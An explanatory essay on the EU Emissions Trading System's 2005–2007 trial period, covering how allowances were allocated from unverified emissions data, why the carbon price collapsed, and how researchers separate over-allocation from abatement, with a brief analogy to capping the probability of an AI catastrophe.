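# The EU carbon price collapse of 2006–2007 and caps on the probability of an AI catastrophe

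## How a cap sets a price, and how the European scheme began

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in rights to emit carbon dioxide (CO2). It opened on 1 January 2005 as the world's first cap-and-trade programme for CO2, and it still operates. Its first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, is remembered mostly for a price collapse. The price of a right to emit one tonne fell from above 30 euros in April 2006 to close to zero a year later, because governments had issued more rights than companies needed.

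In a cap-and-trade scheme, a regulator sets a cap on the total tonnes of emissions it will allow in a given period. It then creates one allowance for each tonne and gives the allowances away or sells them. After each year, every emitter must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted, and the regulator cancels those allowances. An emitter with too few allowances has to buy more, and one with too many can sell the surplus. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, call the allowances the currency of a carbon market.

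In an emissions trading system, supply and demand set the price, whereas under a carbon tax the government sets it (Mehling and Gardiner, 2026, *Emissions Trading*). The choice matters a good deal when forecasts are poor. A tax based on a bad forecast leaves emissions higher or lower than the government hoped, while a cap based on a bad forecast still limits emissions but leaves the price higher or lower than expected.

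### Two factories and a price

Two imaginary factories, A and B, would each emit 100 tonnes a year without the trading system, so their business-as-usual emissions total 200 tonnes. The regulator sets a cap of 160 tonnes and gives each factory 80 free allowances, so together they must cut 40 tonnes.

Each further tonne of emissions costs more to cut. Suppose that after a factory has cut *x* tonnes, cutting one more costs *x* euros at A and 3*x* euros at B. If each factory cut 20 tonnes, the last tonne would cost A 20 euros and B 60 euros. B would pay A anything under 60 euros for an allowance, and A could free one up by cutting another tonne for little more than 20. They therefore have a reason to trade until the last tonne costs both of them the same, which happens when A has cut 30 tonnes and B has cut 10. The next tonne then costs 30 euros at either factory, so the price of an allowance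 is 30 euros.

| | Factory A | Factory B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business-as-usual emissions (tonnes) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Free allowances | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Cost if each cuts 20 tonnes without trading | €200 | €600 | €800 |
| Cut with trading (tonnes) | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Emissions with trading (tonnes) | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Cost of that cut | €450 | €150 | €600 |
| Allowances traded at €30 | sells 10 | buys 10 | – |
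| Cost after the trade | €150 | €450 | €600 |

Trade leaves emissions unchanged but cuts the bill from 800 euros to 600, and both factories are better off. This is the standard economic case for emissions trading. *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective* (Ellerman and Joskow, 2008) explains that a single price shows all participants the same amount worth spending to avoid a tonne, so the limit is met in the cheapest way.

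Traders would say that A, with 80 allowances and 70 tonnes of emissions, is long by 10 and that B is short by 10. In the European scheme, Drax, the largest coal-fired power station in the United Kingdom, received about 14.6 million allowances for 2005 and had to surrender 20.8 million, so it was short by 6.2 million. Ellerman and Joskow traced the allowances it used through the official registry and found that Drax covered slightly more than a quarter of the gap with British allowances and the rest with allowances from abroad.

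The factories got their allowances for free, but this does not affect the price, which depends on the total number of allowances and the demand for them. If the regulator had given all 160 to B, A would have bought 70 of them, each factory would have made the same cuts, and the price would still have been 30 euros. A factory that uses an allowance to cover a tonne can no longer sell it, so using it costs the market price however the factory got it. Free allocation does affect who ends up richer.

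### When the cap does not bind

The example yields a simple formula. At a price of *p* euros, A cuts *p* tonnes and B cuts *p*/3, which makes 4*p*/3 together. The cut they need is business-as-usual emissions minus the cap. Setting the two equal gives

*p* = ¾ × (business-as-usual emissions − cap)

for as long as the bracket is positive. The ¾ belongs to these two factories, but the principle is general: the price equals the cost of the last tonne that somebody must avoid to bring emissions down to the cap.

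Now raise the cap to 210 tonnes. The factories carry on as before, emit 200 tonnes and have 10 allowances left over. Nobody needs to cut anything, and nobody needs to buy. The holders of the spare allowances will take whatever they can get for them, and competition among them pushes the price to zero. Economists call this a non-binding cap: participants meet it without changing anything they do. **If the cap is at or above business-as-usual emissions, the price tends to zero.**

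The phrase "tends to" allows for two complications. One is banking, which means keeping unused allowances for a later year or trading period. A company will pay something for an allowance it doesn't need today if it may need it in three years. The other is uncertainty. While a period is running, nobody knows for certain whether the cap will bind, so an allowance keeps some value as insurance against a shortage. That value falls as the end of the period approaches and the surplus becomes obvious.

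A cap can fail in this way even if it is set below expected emissions. Suppose the regulator wants a gentle start and sets the cap at 196 tonnes, 2 percent below the 200 it expects. The formula gives a price of 3 euros. If a mild winter or a slower economy then brings business-as-usual emissions down to 190 tonnes, the cap no longer binds and the price falls to zero. With a cap of 100 tonnes, the same surprise would only lower the price from 75 euros to 67.50, and the scheme would keep working.

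Ellerman and Joskow argue that the cap in the EU's first trading period had some chance of being non-binding from the start, even if every forecast was honest. Weather, growth and other factors can shift business-as-usual emissions by as much as 5 to 10 percent, they point out, and governments were aiming for a cut of one or two percentage points at most.

Whether a cap binds depends on business-as-usual emissions, meaning what emissions would have been without the scheme. Bayer and Aklin stress that once a trading system is running, nobody can observe these emissions and researchers can only estimate them. A regulator setting a cap has a similar problem, because it has to compare the cap with a forecast.

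### The trial period, 2005 to 2007

The EU adopted emissions trading partly because other options had been ruled out. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the EU's fifteen member states at the time had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 8 percent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. By the early 2000s emissions were rising again and the target looked out of reach. Member states had already rejected an EU-wide carbon tax in the 1990s. Cap and trade was compatible with the treaty and guaranteed a limit on a large part of emissions. According to Ellerman and Joskow, it was also the only other instrument available. Europe had hardly any experience with it beyond small experiments in the United Kingdom and Denmark.

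So the EU began with a pilot phase from 2005 to 2007, which the European Commission, its executive body, describes as "learning by doing" ahead of the Kyoto commitments. The aim was to have a carbon price, a functioning market and a system for reporting emissions in place by 2008, and nobody expected deep cuts in emissions before then.

The trial phase was prepared in a hurry. The Commission proposed the law in October 2001, when the trade publisher Point Carbon considered a launch by 2005 unlikely. The European Parliament and Council adopted the final text, *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), in October 2003, less than fifteen months before trading was to begin. Ten more countries joined the Union in May 2004. On opening day, only Denmark had a working registry, the electronic system of accounts in which companies hold their allowances. Poland's did not start until about a year and a half later.

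The scheme covered about 12,000 installations: power stations, other large combustion plants, oil refineries, and factories making iron and steel, cement, glass, ceramics, pulp and paper. Together they produced about half of the EU's CO2 emissions. The scheme excluded transport, the heating of most buildings, and all other greenhouse gases. The directive required governments to give away at least 95 percent of the allowances for the first three years.

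Governments issued each year's allowances by 28 February. By 31 March every operator needed a satisfactory, independently verified report of its emissions in the previous year. An operator without one could not transfer allowances until it had one. By 30 April each operator had to surrender enough allowances to cover those emissions. An operator that fell short paid a fine of 40 euros for each missing tonne, and the authorities published its name. It still had to surrender the missing allowances the following year, so it could not pay the fine instead of buying them.

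Most operators calculated their emissions from the fuel they burned and standard emission factors, rather than measuring them at the chimney. An outside verifier checked the result, much as an auditor checks a company's accounts. These calculations also involve estimates, but of past emissions, which can be traced through records such as fuel invoices.

Two timing rules affected the price. First, new allowances arrived in February, two months before the deadline for the previous year, so a company could cover last year's shortfall with this year's allocation. Second, companies could carry spare allowances forward from 2005 to 2006 or 2007, but in practice they could not carry them past the end of 2007 into the second period. The directive allowed governments to replace leftover trial-period allowances with new ones but did not require it. This restriction removed the main reason to pay for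 a surplus allowance. The EU wanted to keep any failures of the trial from affecting the years that counted for Kyoto. Ellerman and Joskow find that reason understandable but still list the restriction among the trial period's major design flaws.

### Twenty-five caps

The EU ETS was designed to limit total emissions, but no single body set the total. Each of the 25 member states drew up a national allocation plan, stating how many allowances it intended to create and how it would share them among its installations. The Commission then had three months to accept the plan or reject all or part of it. The European cap was the sum of the 25 approved figures.

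The United States had done this differently in its sulphur dioxide programme, the earlier model for large-scale emissions trading. Congress wrote the national cap and the initial allocations into a law signed in November 1990, more than four years before the programme started. In Europe the total cap was still unsettled when trading began. In its *Further guidance on allocation plans for the 2008 to 2012 trading period* (2005), the Commission conceded that approving the plans had taken about 15 months, much longer than the directive provided for, and that the delay had created uncertainty for companies across the market. Greece's plan, the last, was approved on 20 June 2005, after companies had been trading allowances for nearly six months without knowing the size of the cap.

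Mondo Visione's *Emissions Trading* (2005) reproduces the Commission's announcement of that day, which gave the final total as about 6.57 billion allowances for 11,428 installations, or roughly 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Germany received 22.8 percent of the allowances, and Germany, the United Kingdom, Poland and Italy together received more than half. The Commission had demanded reductions in 14 of the 25 plans, which removed over 290 million allowances, about 4 percent of what governments had asked for.

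That review was the main check on governments, which had little incentive to limit the allowances they gave out. A company in any member state could use an allowance from any other, so a government that gave its own industry extra allowances loosened the limit for the whole Union. Its companies kept those allowances, while the effect on the price was spread across 25 countries. But the Commission had little to check the plans against, because the governments' figures for past and future emissions were largely unverified estimates.

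### From tonnes to probabilities

A cap could also limit risk. A regulator could issue a limited number of tradable permits, each giving the right to impose a fixed small probability of catastrophe, say one in a million. A company that released an artificial intelligence (AI) model would surrender enough permits to match the chance that the model causes a catastrophe. No such market exists, although there are published proposals to limit the probability itself. European governments guessed at business-as-usual emissions, but within sixteen months of the carbon scheme's launch they had verified figures for what installations had emitted, and could see how far off the guesses were. The probability of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against records such as fuel invoices, so both the baseline for the cap and the number of permits each company had to surrender would be estimates. What does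 a cap achieve, and what does its price mean, when people can only estimate the capped quantity?

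## How allowances for 2005 to 2007 were set from unverified data

In early 2004, European governments had to cap emissions that nobody had yet measured. Their national allocation plans were due on 31 March, but Ellerman and Joskow report that only five arrived on time. In *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006) reviewed the experience of ten countries that together received more than 70 percent of all allowances, and found that most had gone through similar steps.

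### From past emissions to allowances

A government first asked operators what each installation had emitted in recent years. It then averaged the figures into a baseline, so that one unusual year would not determine a plant's allocation for the whole period. Countries averaged differently, which could change a plant's baseline even when its data were accurate. For example, an imaginary cement works might have emitted 80, 100, 90, 110, 100 and 120 thousand tonnes of CO2 in the six years from 1998 to 2003. The average of all six years is 100. The United Kingdom used six years but let firms drop the lowest, which gives 104. Germany and Spain averaged three years, and the latest three give 110. In Denmark and the Czech Republic, a plant whose most recent year was above its average could use that year instead, which gives 120.

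Governments then had to forecast what their installations would emit in 2005–2007, because none wanted to set a total far from that amount. The Commission's guidance told them to set the national total at expected emissions, or at a level compatible with the country's Kyoto target if that was lower. In practice the Kyoto targets had little influence. Buchner and colleagues compared the totals with recent emissions and found that those of Poland, the Czech Republic, Sweden, Spain and Denmark were 3 to 13 percent higher. The totals for Italy, Ireland, Germany and Hungary were very close to recent emissions, and only the United Kingdom's was clearly lower, by 10 percent.

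Governments then divided the total among sectors. Most gave industry enough allowances to cover its forecast emissions and left any expected shortage to power stations. Electricity companies faced no competition from outside the EU, and many could cut emissions fairly cheaply by burning gas instead of coal.

Within a sector, each plant usually received a share in proportion to its baseline:

plant's allowances = (sector total − amounts held back) × plant's baseline ÷ sum of all baselines in the sector

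Suppose the cement works has a baseline of 104 thousand tonnes and its sector has a baseline of 1,040 thousand. The government expects the sector's emissions to grow by 5 percent, to 1,092 thousand, and holds back 42 thousand allowances for plants not yet built. The works gets a tenth of the remaining 1,050 thousand, or 105 thousand allowances a year.

If only the works overstates its past emissions, it gains allowances mainly at the expense of the other plants in the sector. But if every plant overstates its emissions by 5 percent, the shares stay the same and the sector total rises by 5 percent, because the forecast starts from an inflated sum. This loosens the cap.

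### Reserves for new entrants

The allowances held back were for new entrants, which were new plants with no past emissions to average. The directive told governments to take account of newcomers' need for allowances. It didn't require them to give the allowances away, but all 25 did. In American trading schemes, newcomers mostly have to buy them. European governments feared that companies would avoid building in a country that charged for allowances its neighbours gave away. For similar reasons, most of them took allowances away from plants that closed, so that no firm could shut a factory, keep its allowances and move production abroad. Convery, Ellerman and De Perthuis (2008), in *The European Carbon Market in Action*, criticise both rules for preserving the old incentives to invest in polluting technology.

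According to Buchner and colleagues, the reserves ranged from 0.5 percent of the national total in Germany and Poland to 6.5 percent in Italy and the United Kingdom. (The International Energy Agency's *UK National Allocation Plan 2005* gives 7.7 percent for the UK reserve.) Poland's government explained its small reserve by saying that existing plants had enough idle capacity to meet much of any new demand. Polish heat plants, for instance, were producing less than a fifth of what they could.

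The size of a reserve also depended on a forecast of how many plants would open. If the reserve ran out, plants that opened later would have to buy allowances in most countries, although Italy promised to buy them for its new plants. If allowances were left over, most governments intended to sell them, generally in 2007, while Germany and Spain planned to cancel them. Where governments sold the leftovers, an oversized reserve would add allowances to the market just as the period was ending.

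### Why the data were poor

Governments already had reasonably good figures for their national CO2 emissions, so most were surprised by how hard it was to allocate allowances to individual installations, as the directive required. They had compiled the national figures from statistics on total energy use, which show how much coal a country burned but not which factory burned it. Only Denmark, which already had its own trading scheme, had collected emissions data for this particular group of plants. Some governments held older data on many of the plants, but these differed by as much as 20 percent from what the firms submitted for the allocation. That gap shows how uncertain the data were, but not whether the firms' figures were too high or too low.

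It was unclear which plants the scheme covered. Convery and colleagues list the vague definition of an installation among the main difficulties of the first allocation plans. The size threshold was also low, so officials had to collect data from thousands of small sites that hardly affected total emissions. In the United Kingdom, 80 percent of the sites produced 6 percent of the emissions.

Many governments also lacked the legal power to demand the data, and with the deadline so close they relied on what firms volunteered. The firms cooperated, because a plant that supplied no data would get no allowances. But governments had little time to verify the data.

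The shortage of data also ruled out some alternatives to using recent emissions. Germany had wanted to base its allocation on 1990, the reference year of the Kyoto Protocol, which would have rewarded plants that had cut their emissions since then. But by 2003 nobody could reconstruct what individual plants had emitted in 1990. Another alternative was benchmarking, which gives a plant allowances according to its output and a standard emission rate, so that a dirty plant gets no more than a clean one with the same output. This required even more data, and plants within a single industry often made different products. The Netherlands developed 120 benchmarks before abandoning the idea. Recent emissions remained the default, and in Hungary the government negotiated even that baseline individually with each large emitter.

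Forecasting was also difficult because no existing economic model covered exactly the installations in the scheme. Officials adapted old models and used the hastily gathered baselines as inputs. Industries argued that their own branch would grow differently from the rest. The British government began with 14 sectors and ended up with 52.

### Reasons to aim high, and some restraints

Allowances were worth money, and a firm's allocation depended on the emissions it reported. A manager who was unsure whether a kiln had emitted 100,000 or 105,000 tonnes in 2001 had an obvious reason to report 105,000. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, describe this incentive to resolve doubts upwards, but warn against exaggerating its effect. Officials looked for internal inconsistencies in a firm's figures and could often check them against other information. Competitors also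 had reason to object to an inflated claim, since within a fixed total, a larger allocation for one firm left less for the others.

This scrutiny works best on differences between firms. Rivals have much less reason to complain when everyone's figures are a little high and officials are still collecting the data they will use to set the total. Sector forecasts limited this inflation somewhat. Each firm wanted enough allowances to cover a good year, but a reasonable sector forecast assumes that not all firms will have a good year at once, so it is lower than the total the firms wanted.

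Governments had their own reasons to set generous totals. A tight total burdened domestic industry, while most of the benefit went to other countries. It could also cost the country money. Polish officials estimated that the Commission's cut to their plan would cost 685 million dollars a year in lost allowance sales and extra expenses, according to a US embassy cable published by Scoop as *Brussels cuts two billion dollars worth of CO2 allowances*.

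Ireland tried to keep such interests away from the allocation. An earlier scandal over similar handouts was being investigated, so the government left the technical work to the independent agency that issued environmental permits. In the other nine countries sampled, Buchner and colleagues describe a long dialogue between government and industry. They see it as more than lobbying, because industry representatives asked for fairness at least as often as for more allowances, and governments acted mainly as referees.

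### What the Commission cut

The Commission never formally rejected a plan, but it used its power to do so as a bargaining tool. It approved plans on condition that the government make certain changes, which the two sides had usually worked out in private beforehand. Ellerman (2009), in *The EU's Emissions Trading Scheme*, calls the process a negotiation in which both sides were looking for an acceptable cap despite very uncertain data. The arrangement also helped governments politically, since they could blame Brussels for a tight allocation.

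The Commission removed 290 million allowances over the three years, a cut of about 4 percent, according to its own announcement. Poland and Italy account for more than 70 percent of that reduction. In March 2005 the European Commission (2005) cut Poland's plan by 141.3 million allowances, or 16.5 percent. The Italian government had wanted allowances for 255.5 million tonnes a year but accepted 232.5 million, according to Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading European Commission approves Italian allocation plan*, a reduction of 69 million over three years. Some later accounts make the cuts look much larger. Convery and colleagues give 290 million as an annual figure, and Ellerman writes that the cap would have been about 15 percent higher without the Commission's review.

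The Commission also refused the British government's request to raise its approved total from 736 million allowances to 756 million, and the government announced that it would go to court, according to Agence Europe's *Unconditional green light to Czech Republic's national plan on emission quotas* (2005).

Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading European Commission approves last allocation plan* records that the Commission also struck out provisions in 13 plans that would have let governments adjust allocations afterwards, for example by taking allowances back from a plant that produced less than expected. Such adjustments would have corrected some bad forecasts, but they would also have weakened the incentive to cut emissions, because a firm gains little by freeing up allowances it expects to lose. The Commission wanted firms to deal with surpluses and shortages by trading, so the allocations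 stood even where the forecasts behind them turned out to be wrong.

### Inflated history, optimistic forecasts and deliberate generosity

A national total could be too high because firms had overstated their past emissions, because forecasters expected too much growth, or because a government knowingly issued more allowances than it forecast firms would need. The verified emissions for 2005, which became public in spring 2006, allow a rough test of each explanation.

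The evidence that firms inflated their past emissions is suggestive but indirect. Ellerman and Buchner compared verified emissions in 2005 with the baselines, most of which were averages for the years around 2002. Emissions were 3.4 percent lower, although the EU was producing about 5.5 percent more electricity and 4 percent more industrial goods than in 2002. In the eight eastern European countries that had joined in 2004, emissions were 7.8 percent below the baselines, although the economy had grown by about 15 percent. Inflated baselines would produce this pattern, but so would real cuts in response to the carbon price or a continuing fall in emissions per unit of output. The baselines also covered different years in different countries. Nobody can separate these explanations cleanly, because the only record of what these plants emitted before 2005 is the one that firms supplied to get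 allowances. Ellerman later concluded that several baselines had contained significant errors, mostly in eastern Europe, and that uncertainty about the baseline was largely responsible for the surplus. His finding does not establish that firms misreported, because the errors were not necessarily exaggerations.

Optimistic forecasts and deliberate generosity are easier to document, because governments published their reasoning. The Polish Ministry of the Environment's *National Allocation Plan for CO2 Emission Allowances* (2004) contains examples of both. The ministry estimated that the installations in the scheme produced 68 percent of Poland's CO2 emissions. Applying that share to its national figures gives a rough idea of what it believed about these installations' emissions, which can be compared with the allowances it requested and with what the installations actually emitted.

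| Polish installations in the scheme | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Emissions in 2001 (68 percent of the national figure) | about 216 |
| Forecast for 2005–2007 (same share, interpolated) | about 251 |
| Allowances the government asked for | 286.2 |
| Allowances the Commission approved | 239.1 |
| Verified emissions in 2005 | 203.1 |

The ministry openly requested about 35 million tonnes a year more than its own forecast. Since the collapse of its communist-era industry, Poland had been emitting far less than the Kyoto Protocol allowed. The ministry drew a path along which national emissions would rise to the Kyoto limit by 2008–2012, and set total allowances at 68 percent of that path. It argued that Poland was far enough below the limit to give every existing source enough allowances to cover its current needs. It described the resulting figures as ceilings that it hoped the country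 would not reach. This was a defensible reading of Poland's treaty obligations, but it produced a cap that the government did not expect to constrain emissions. The Commission objected that the plan exceeded projected emissions, according to *Commission conditionally accepts Polish NAP*, a report on the environmental news site edie.

The forecast was also about 48 million tonnes too high, judging by the first year. The ministry expected emissions to rise in every sector between 2001 and 2005–2007, from 8.7 percent at heat plants to 37.8 percent at cement works and 39.3 percent in sugar production. Some of the expected rise was recovery from a bad 2001, when cement production was more than 20 percent below its 1999 level and poor weather had hurt the sugar harvest. The ministry also added a safety margin of 13.6 percent to the basic allocation for sugar, so that factories would not have to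 buy allowances if the weather was poor again.

The ministry assumed that Poland's economy would grow by 14.8 percent between 2002 and 2005, very close to what the eastern member states achieved together, so its forecast for the economy as a whole was not obviously the problem. But it also assumed that most industries would emit about as much per unit of output as in 2001. If emissions per unit fell faster than assumed, total emissions could grow less than forecast even if the economy grew as expected. The estimate for 2001 may also have been too high, since verified emissions in 2005 were some 13 million tonnes lower despite four years of growth.

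The ministry may well have believed its forecast. According to the US embassy cable, the Commission's cut was expected to turn Poland from a seller of allowances into a buyer, but Polish installations emitted 36 million tonnes less in 2005 than even the reduced total allowed. The cable fits an honest mistake at least as well as a bluff, though it is weak evidence of sincerity because a government that has just lost a negotiation has reason to overstate the damage.

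The Commission cut the Polish plan by 47 million tonnes a year, which removed the 35 million that the government had added to its own forecast and about 12 million of the forecast itself. The remaining error in the forecast was much harder to find. The plan showed that the request exceeded the forecast, but to show that the forecast was wrong, the Commission would have needed better data on Polish plants than the government had, and no such data existed until the first verified reports came in.

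Britain's plan also relied on unverified past emissions, a rule that favoured higher baselines, and forecasts for 52 sectors. Yet British installations emitted considerably more in 2005 than their allowances covered. The government had set its total allocation 10 percent below recent emissions and imposed the shortage on power stations. Ellerman and Buchner suggest that unexpectedly high gas prices may have added to the shortage by making coal more attractive.

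## What over-allocation means and how much there was

Britain had a shortage, but the 23 countries with data for 2005 had a combined surplus of 81.3 million allowances, or 3.9 percent of the allowances issued. Governments had given installations 2,087.9 million allowances, and the installations had emitted 2,006.6 million tonnes.

Ellerman and Buchner pointed out that the surplus could reflect real cuts in emissions, although many people took it as proof that governments had issued too many allowances. A company that reduces its emissions in order to sell or bank allowances looks the same in the data as one that received too many. Weather and production could also have differed from what governments expected when they set the totals.

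### Two meanings of the word

Ellerman and Buchner define over-allocation strictly, as issuing more allowances than are needed to cover business-as-usual emissions. Much of the public debate used a looser definition, in which a cap is too generous if it requires some cuts but fewer than the speaker wants. If the aim is to cut emissions by 5 percent and the cap requires only 2 percent, a critic might call the missing 3 percent over-allocation. Ellerman and Buchner prefer the strict definition because everyone can agree that a cap above business-as-usual emissions is too high, while people disagree about how ambitious a cap should be. Some statistics, such as those in Graichen and Graichen's *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (2007), count the whole gap between allowances and emissions as over-allocation, whatever its cause.

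Under the strict definition, a surplus has two parts:

allowances − emissions = (allowances − business-as-usual emissions) + (business-as-usual emissions − emissions)

The first bracket is over-allocation. The second is abatement, the emissions that companies avoided because of the trading scheme. The official registries show only the left-hand side, the surplus. Business-as-usual emissions appear in both brackets and cancel out, so the same surplus is consistent with different estimates of them. If business-as-usual emissions for 2005 were 2,030 million tonnes, the surplus of 81 million consisted of 58 million in over-allocation and 23 million in abatement. If they were 2,100 million, companies avoided 93 million tonnes, and the allowances they received fell 12 million short of business-as-usual emissions.

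Weather and output affect the first bracket because they raise or lower business-as-usual emissions after the government has set the cap. Ellerman and Buchner object to calling a plant over-allocated merely because it produced less than expected, unless one would also call a plant under-allocated because it produced more than expected.

The weather can turn a surplus of allowances into a shortage. In the Nordic countries, power stations that burn fuel supply the electricity that hydropower can't. Graichen and Graichen explain that a rainy summer in 2005 left Danish and Finnish power stations with spare allowances, while a hot, dry 2006 left them short.

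### Who had the surplus in 2005

| | Allowances (million) | Verified emissions (million tonnes) | Difference (million) | Difference (% of allowances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +6.9 | +51.1 |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +30.1 | +12.8 |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +20.9 | +4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −36.4 | −17.7 |
| All 23 countries | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +81.3 | +3.9 |

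These are Ellerman and Buchner's figures from October 2006, when some installations had not yet reported. They estimated the Polish totals from the installations that had. Later counts put Poland's emissions slightly lower, at 203.1 million tonnes.

The differences between sectors were just as large. Power and heat plants were short by 28 million allowances, or 2.4 percent, much as most governments had intended. Every industrial sector had a surplus: 20 percent in both iron, steel and coke and pulp and paper, 18 percent in ceramics, 10 percent in glass, and about 7 percent in both cement and refineries. Within the power sector, plants in the fifteen older member states were short by 63 million allowances, while those in eastern Europe had a surplus of 35 million.

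The steel industry's surplus is partly a matter of accounting. Steelworks produce a combustible gas in their blast furnaces, and some of them pipe it to a power station to be burned. The power station reports the emissions, but the government gave the allowances to the steelworks. The registry therefore shows a surplus at the steelworks and a shortfall at the power station, even though the steelworks normally hands over the allowances along with the gas. When Graichen and Graichen corrected for this in Belgium, the steel industry's surplus fell from 37 percent to 5 percent, and the power and heat plants went from a 15 percent shortfall to a 3 percent surplus.

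Most of the individual surpluses were small. On average over 2005 and 2006, about 6,500 installations had up to 100,000 more allowances than they needed each year, while about 2,400 had a shortage of up to that size. Graichen and Graichen conclude that the allocation rules tended to be too generous, and that the many small surpluses made up a significant part of the total.

The 3.9 percent figure excludes allowances that governments had not yet distributed, mainly the reserves for new plants and for auctions. Ellerman and Buchner divided the three-year total by three and found another 85 million allowances for 2005, which raises the surplus to about 8 percent. The Commission, in an announcement carried by Mondo Visione, reported reserves of 73.4 million allowances a year for the 21 countries that then had working registries. Ellerman and Buchner expected governments to issue most of the reserves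 before the end of 2007.

Timing also distorted some national figures. Denmark handed out 40 percent of its allowances in 2005 and 30 percent in each of the next two years. Its surplus in 2005 was 29 percent, but it would have been about 15 percent if Denmark had handed out the same amount each year.

### The net ratio

A surplus can have causes other than over-allocation, so Ellerman and Buchner looked at how it was spread among plants. Under a cap that binds, some plants cut emissions cheaply and sell allowances, and others buy them. Some plants also have a good year and others a bad one. A country should therefore have many long plants, with more allowances than emissions, and many short ones, with fewer. If almost every plant is long, these differences don't explain the surplus well, and over-allocation becomes more likely.

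They measure this with a net ratio. To calculate it, add up the surpluses of all the long installations in a country, which gives the gross long position, and the shortages of all the short ones, which gives the gross short position. The difference is the net position. Then

net ratio = net position ÷ gross position on the same side

with a plus sign for a country that is long overall and a minus sign for one that is short.

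In Lithuania, 90 of the 100 installations were long, by a total of 6.907 million allowances. Three were short, by a total of only 7,046, and the other seven broke even. The country was long by 6.900 million overall, and dividing that by 6.907 million gives a ratio of +1.0. In the United Kingdom, 348 installations were short by a total of 50.9 million allowances, and 344 were long by a total of 14.5 million. The country was short by 36.4 million overall, and dividing that by 50.9 million gives a ratio of −0.72. Germany had many long installations and many short ones, and its ratio was about +0.45.

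No theory determines how high the ratio must be to indicate over-allocation. Ellerman and Buchner chose +0.6, which they considered a fairly low threshold. Eleven countries fell below it. The other twelve, including Poland, France and the Czech Republic, received 29 percent of all allowances and needed about 24 percent to cover their emissions. The difference is roughly 100 million allowances, which Ellerman and Buchner estimated may have been the size of over-allocation in 2005. This is higher than the EU's surplus of 81 million because it does not subtract the shortages in countries such as Britain and Spain.

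The estimate assumes that none of the surplus in those twelve countries came from abatement or from unusual conditions in 2005. This assumption seems too strong, because Denmark and Finland both had ratios above +0.95 even though part of their surplus came from the rain, and part of Denmark's from the uneven yearly distribution of its allowances. A wet summer reduces emissions at nearly every fuel-burning power station at once, which produces the same high ratio as giving every plant too many allowances. The two countries account for about a fifth of the estimated over-allocation. Ellerman and Buchner accept that special circumstances can rebut the presumption that a high ratio means over-allocation.

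The estimate may be too low in other respects, because it leaves out the undistributed reserves and industries that received too much in countries below the threshold. Ellerman and Buchner treat a generous allocation to one industry as an internal matter if the country offsets it by giving another industry less.

### Estimating how far emissions fell

To estimate abatement, researchers have to reconstruct business-as-usual emissions. Ellerman and Buchner began with the firms' own baselines, which added up to 2,078 million tonnes, 71 million more than verified emissions in 2005.

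They then projected the baseline forward to 2005, using economic growth and the trend in CO2 intensity (CO2 emitted per unit of output). The economies of the 23 countries had grown by 5.8 percent since 2002, and their CO2 intensity had fallen by about 0.8 percent a year between 2000 and 2004. A country-by-country calculation put business-as-usual emissions in 2005 at 2,150 million tonnes, which implied abatement of 144 million tonnes. A simpler assumption, that emissions would have grown by 1 to 2 percent a year, implied abatement of about 130 to 200 million tonnes.

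The result depends heavily on which trend one projects. In the second half of the 1990s, CO2 intensity fell by 2.7 percent a year. If it had fallen that fast again after 2002, business-as-usual emissions in 2005 would have been only about 2,025 million tonnes, and abatement less than 20 million. Ellerman and Buchner preferred the slower, more recent trend because nothing in the data up to 2004 suggested a return to the earlier pace.

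Inflated baselines are the other main problem. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that true abatement would be zero if baselines were biased upward by 5 percent in the older member states and 12 percent in eastern Europe. They thought errors this large were likely at individual installations, but too large to be the average.

The regional results suggest some bias in the baselines. At face value, they show that eastern European installations cut their emissions by 12.1 percent and western ones by 5.4 percent. But eastern firms had less experience responding to markets, and delays in approving plans and opening registries had kept many of them from trading. The gap is therefore more likely to reflect more exaggerated baselines in the east than deeper cuts. Ellerman and Buchner suggested that halving the calculated abatement, to around 70 million tonnes, would be reasonable, but they called that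 figure arbitrary. They were more confident that the true amount lay between 50 and 200 million tonnes.

If installations abated 50 million tonnes, the remaining 31 million of the surplus was over-allocation for the EU as a whole. If they abated 144 million, their allowances were 62 million below business-as-usual emissions. Even then, some countries could have issued too many allowances, with their excess outweighed by shortages elsewhere.

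In a later paper, Ellerman and Buchner added the data for 2006 and found that emissions over the two years were about 3 percent below allowances. Kettner, Köppl and Schleicher (2010), in *The EU Emission Trading Scheme*, summarise their estimates as 130 to 220 million tonnes of abatement a year and over-allocation of up to 125 million allowances a year. In *EU ETS, phase 1* (2009), Buchner later estimated much less abatement, probably 120 to 300 million tonnes over all three years.

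Even within one country, estimates of abatement depend heavily on the method. In *A Top-down and Bottom-up look at Emissions Abatement in Germany*, Ellerman and Feilhauer (2008) estimated German abatement for 2005–2007 in two ways. The first extended the 2000–2004 trend in CO2 intensity and counted everything below it as abatement, which gave 121.9 million tonnes. They treat this as an upper limit because it also includes the effects of fuel prices and support for renewable energy. The second simulated German power stations hour by hour, with and without the carbon price, and gave 13.2 million tonnes. They treat this as a lower limit because it includes only fuel switching in the power sector.

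The trend method also had the odd result of showing the most abatement in 2007, when allowances were almost worthless. Similarly, Agence Europe's *2007 verified emissions from eu ets businesses up slightly* reports that EU-wide emissions rose by 0.68 percent that year, after adjustment for installations joining and leaving the scheme, while the economy grew by 2.8 percent. Emissions per unit of output can clearly fall for reasons other than the current carbon price.

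Ellerman and Feilhauer offer two explanations. First, the winters at the start of the period were cold and gas was expensive, so the straight-line trend probably understates abatement in 2005 and 2006. Both conditions reversed in 2007. Second, some improvements were permanent. A company that made a power station more efficient in 2005, expecting a higher carbon price from 2008, would not undo the work just because the price fell for a year. Both explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that the yearly estimates are much less reliable than the three-year total.

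Bogachev and Venmans (2026) avoid projecting a trend by comparing installations in the scheme with industrial installations outside it, matched by country, sector and initial emissions. If the two groups would have developed in the same way without the scheme, the difference between them measures its effect.

### Three years of data and a statistical model

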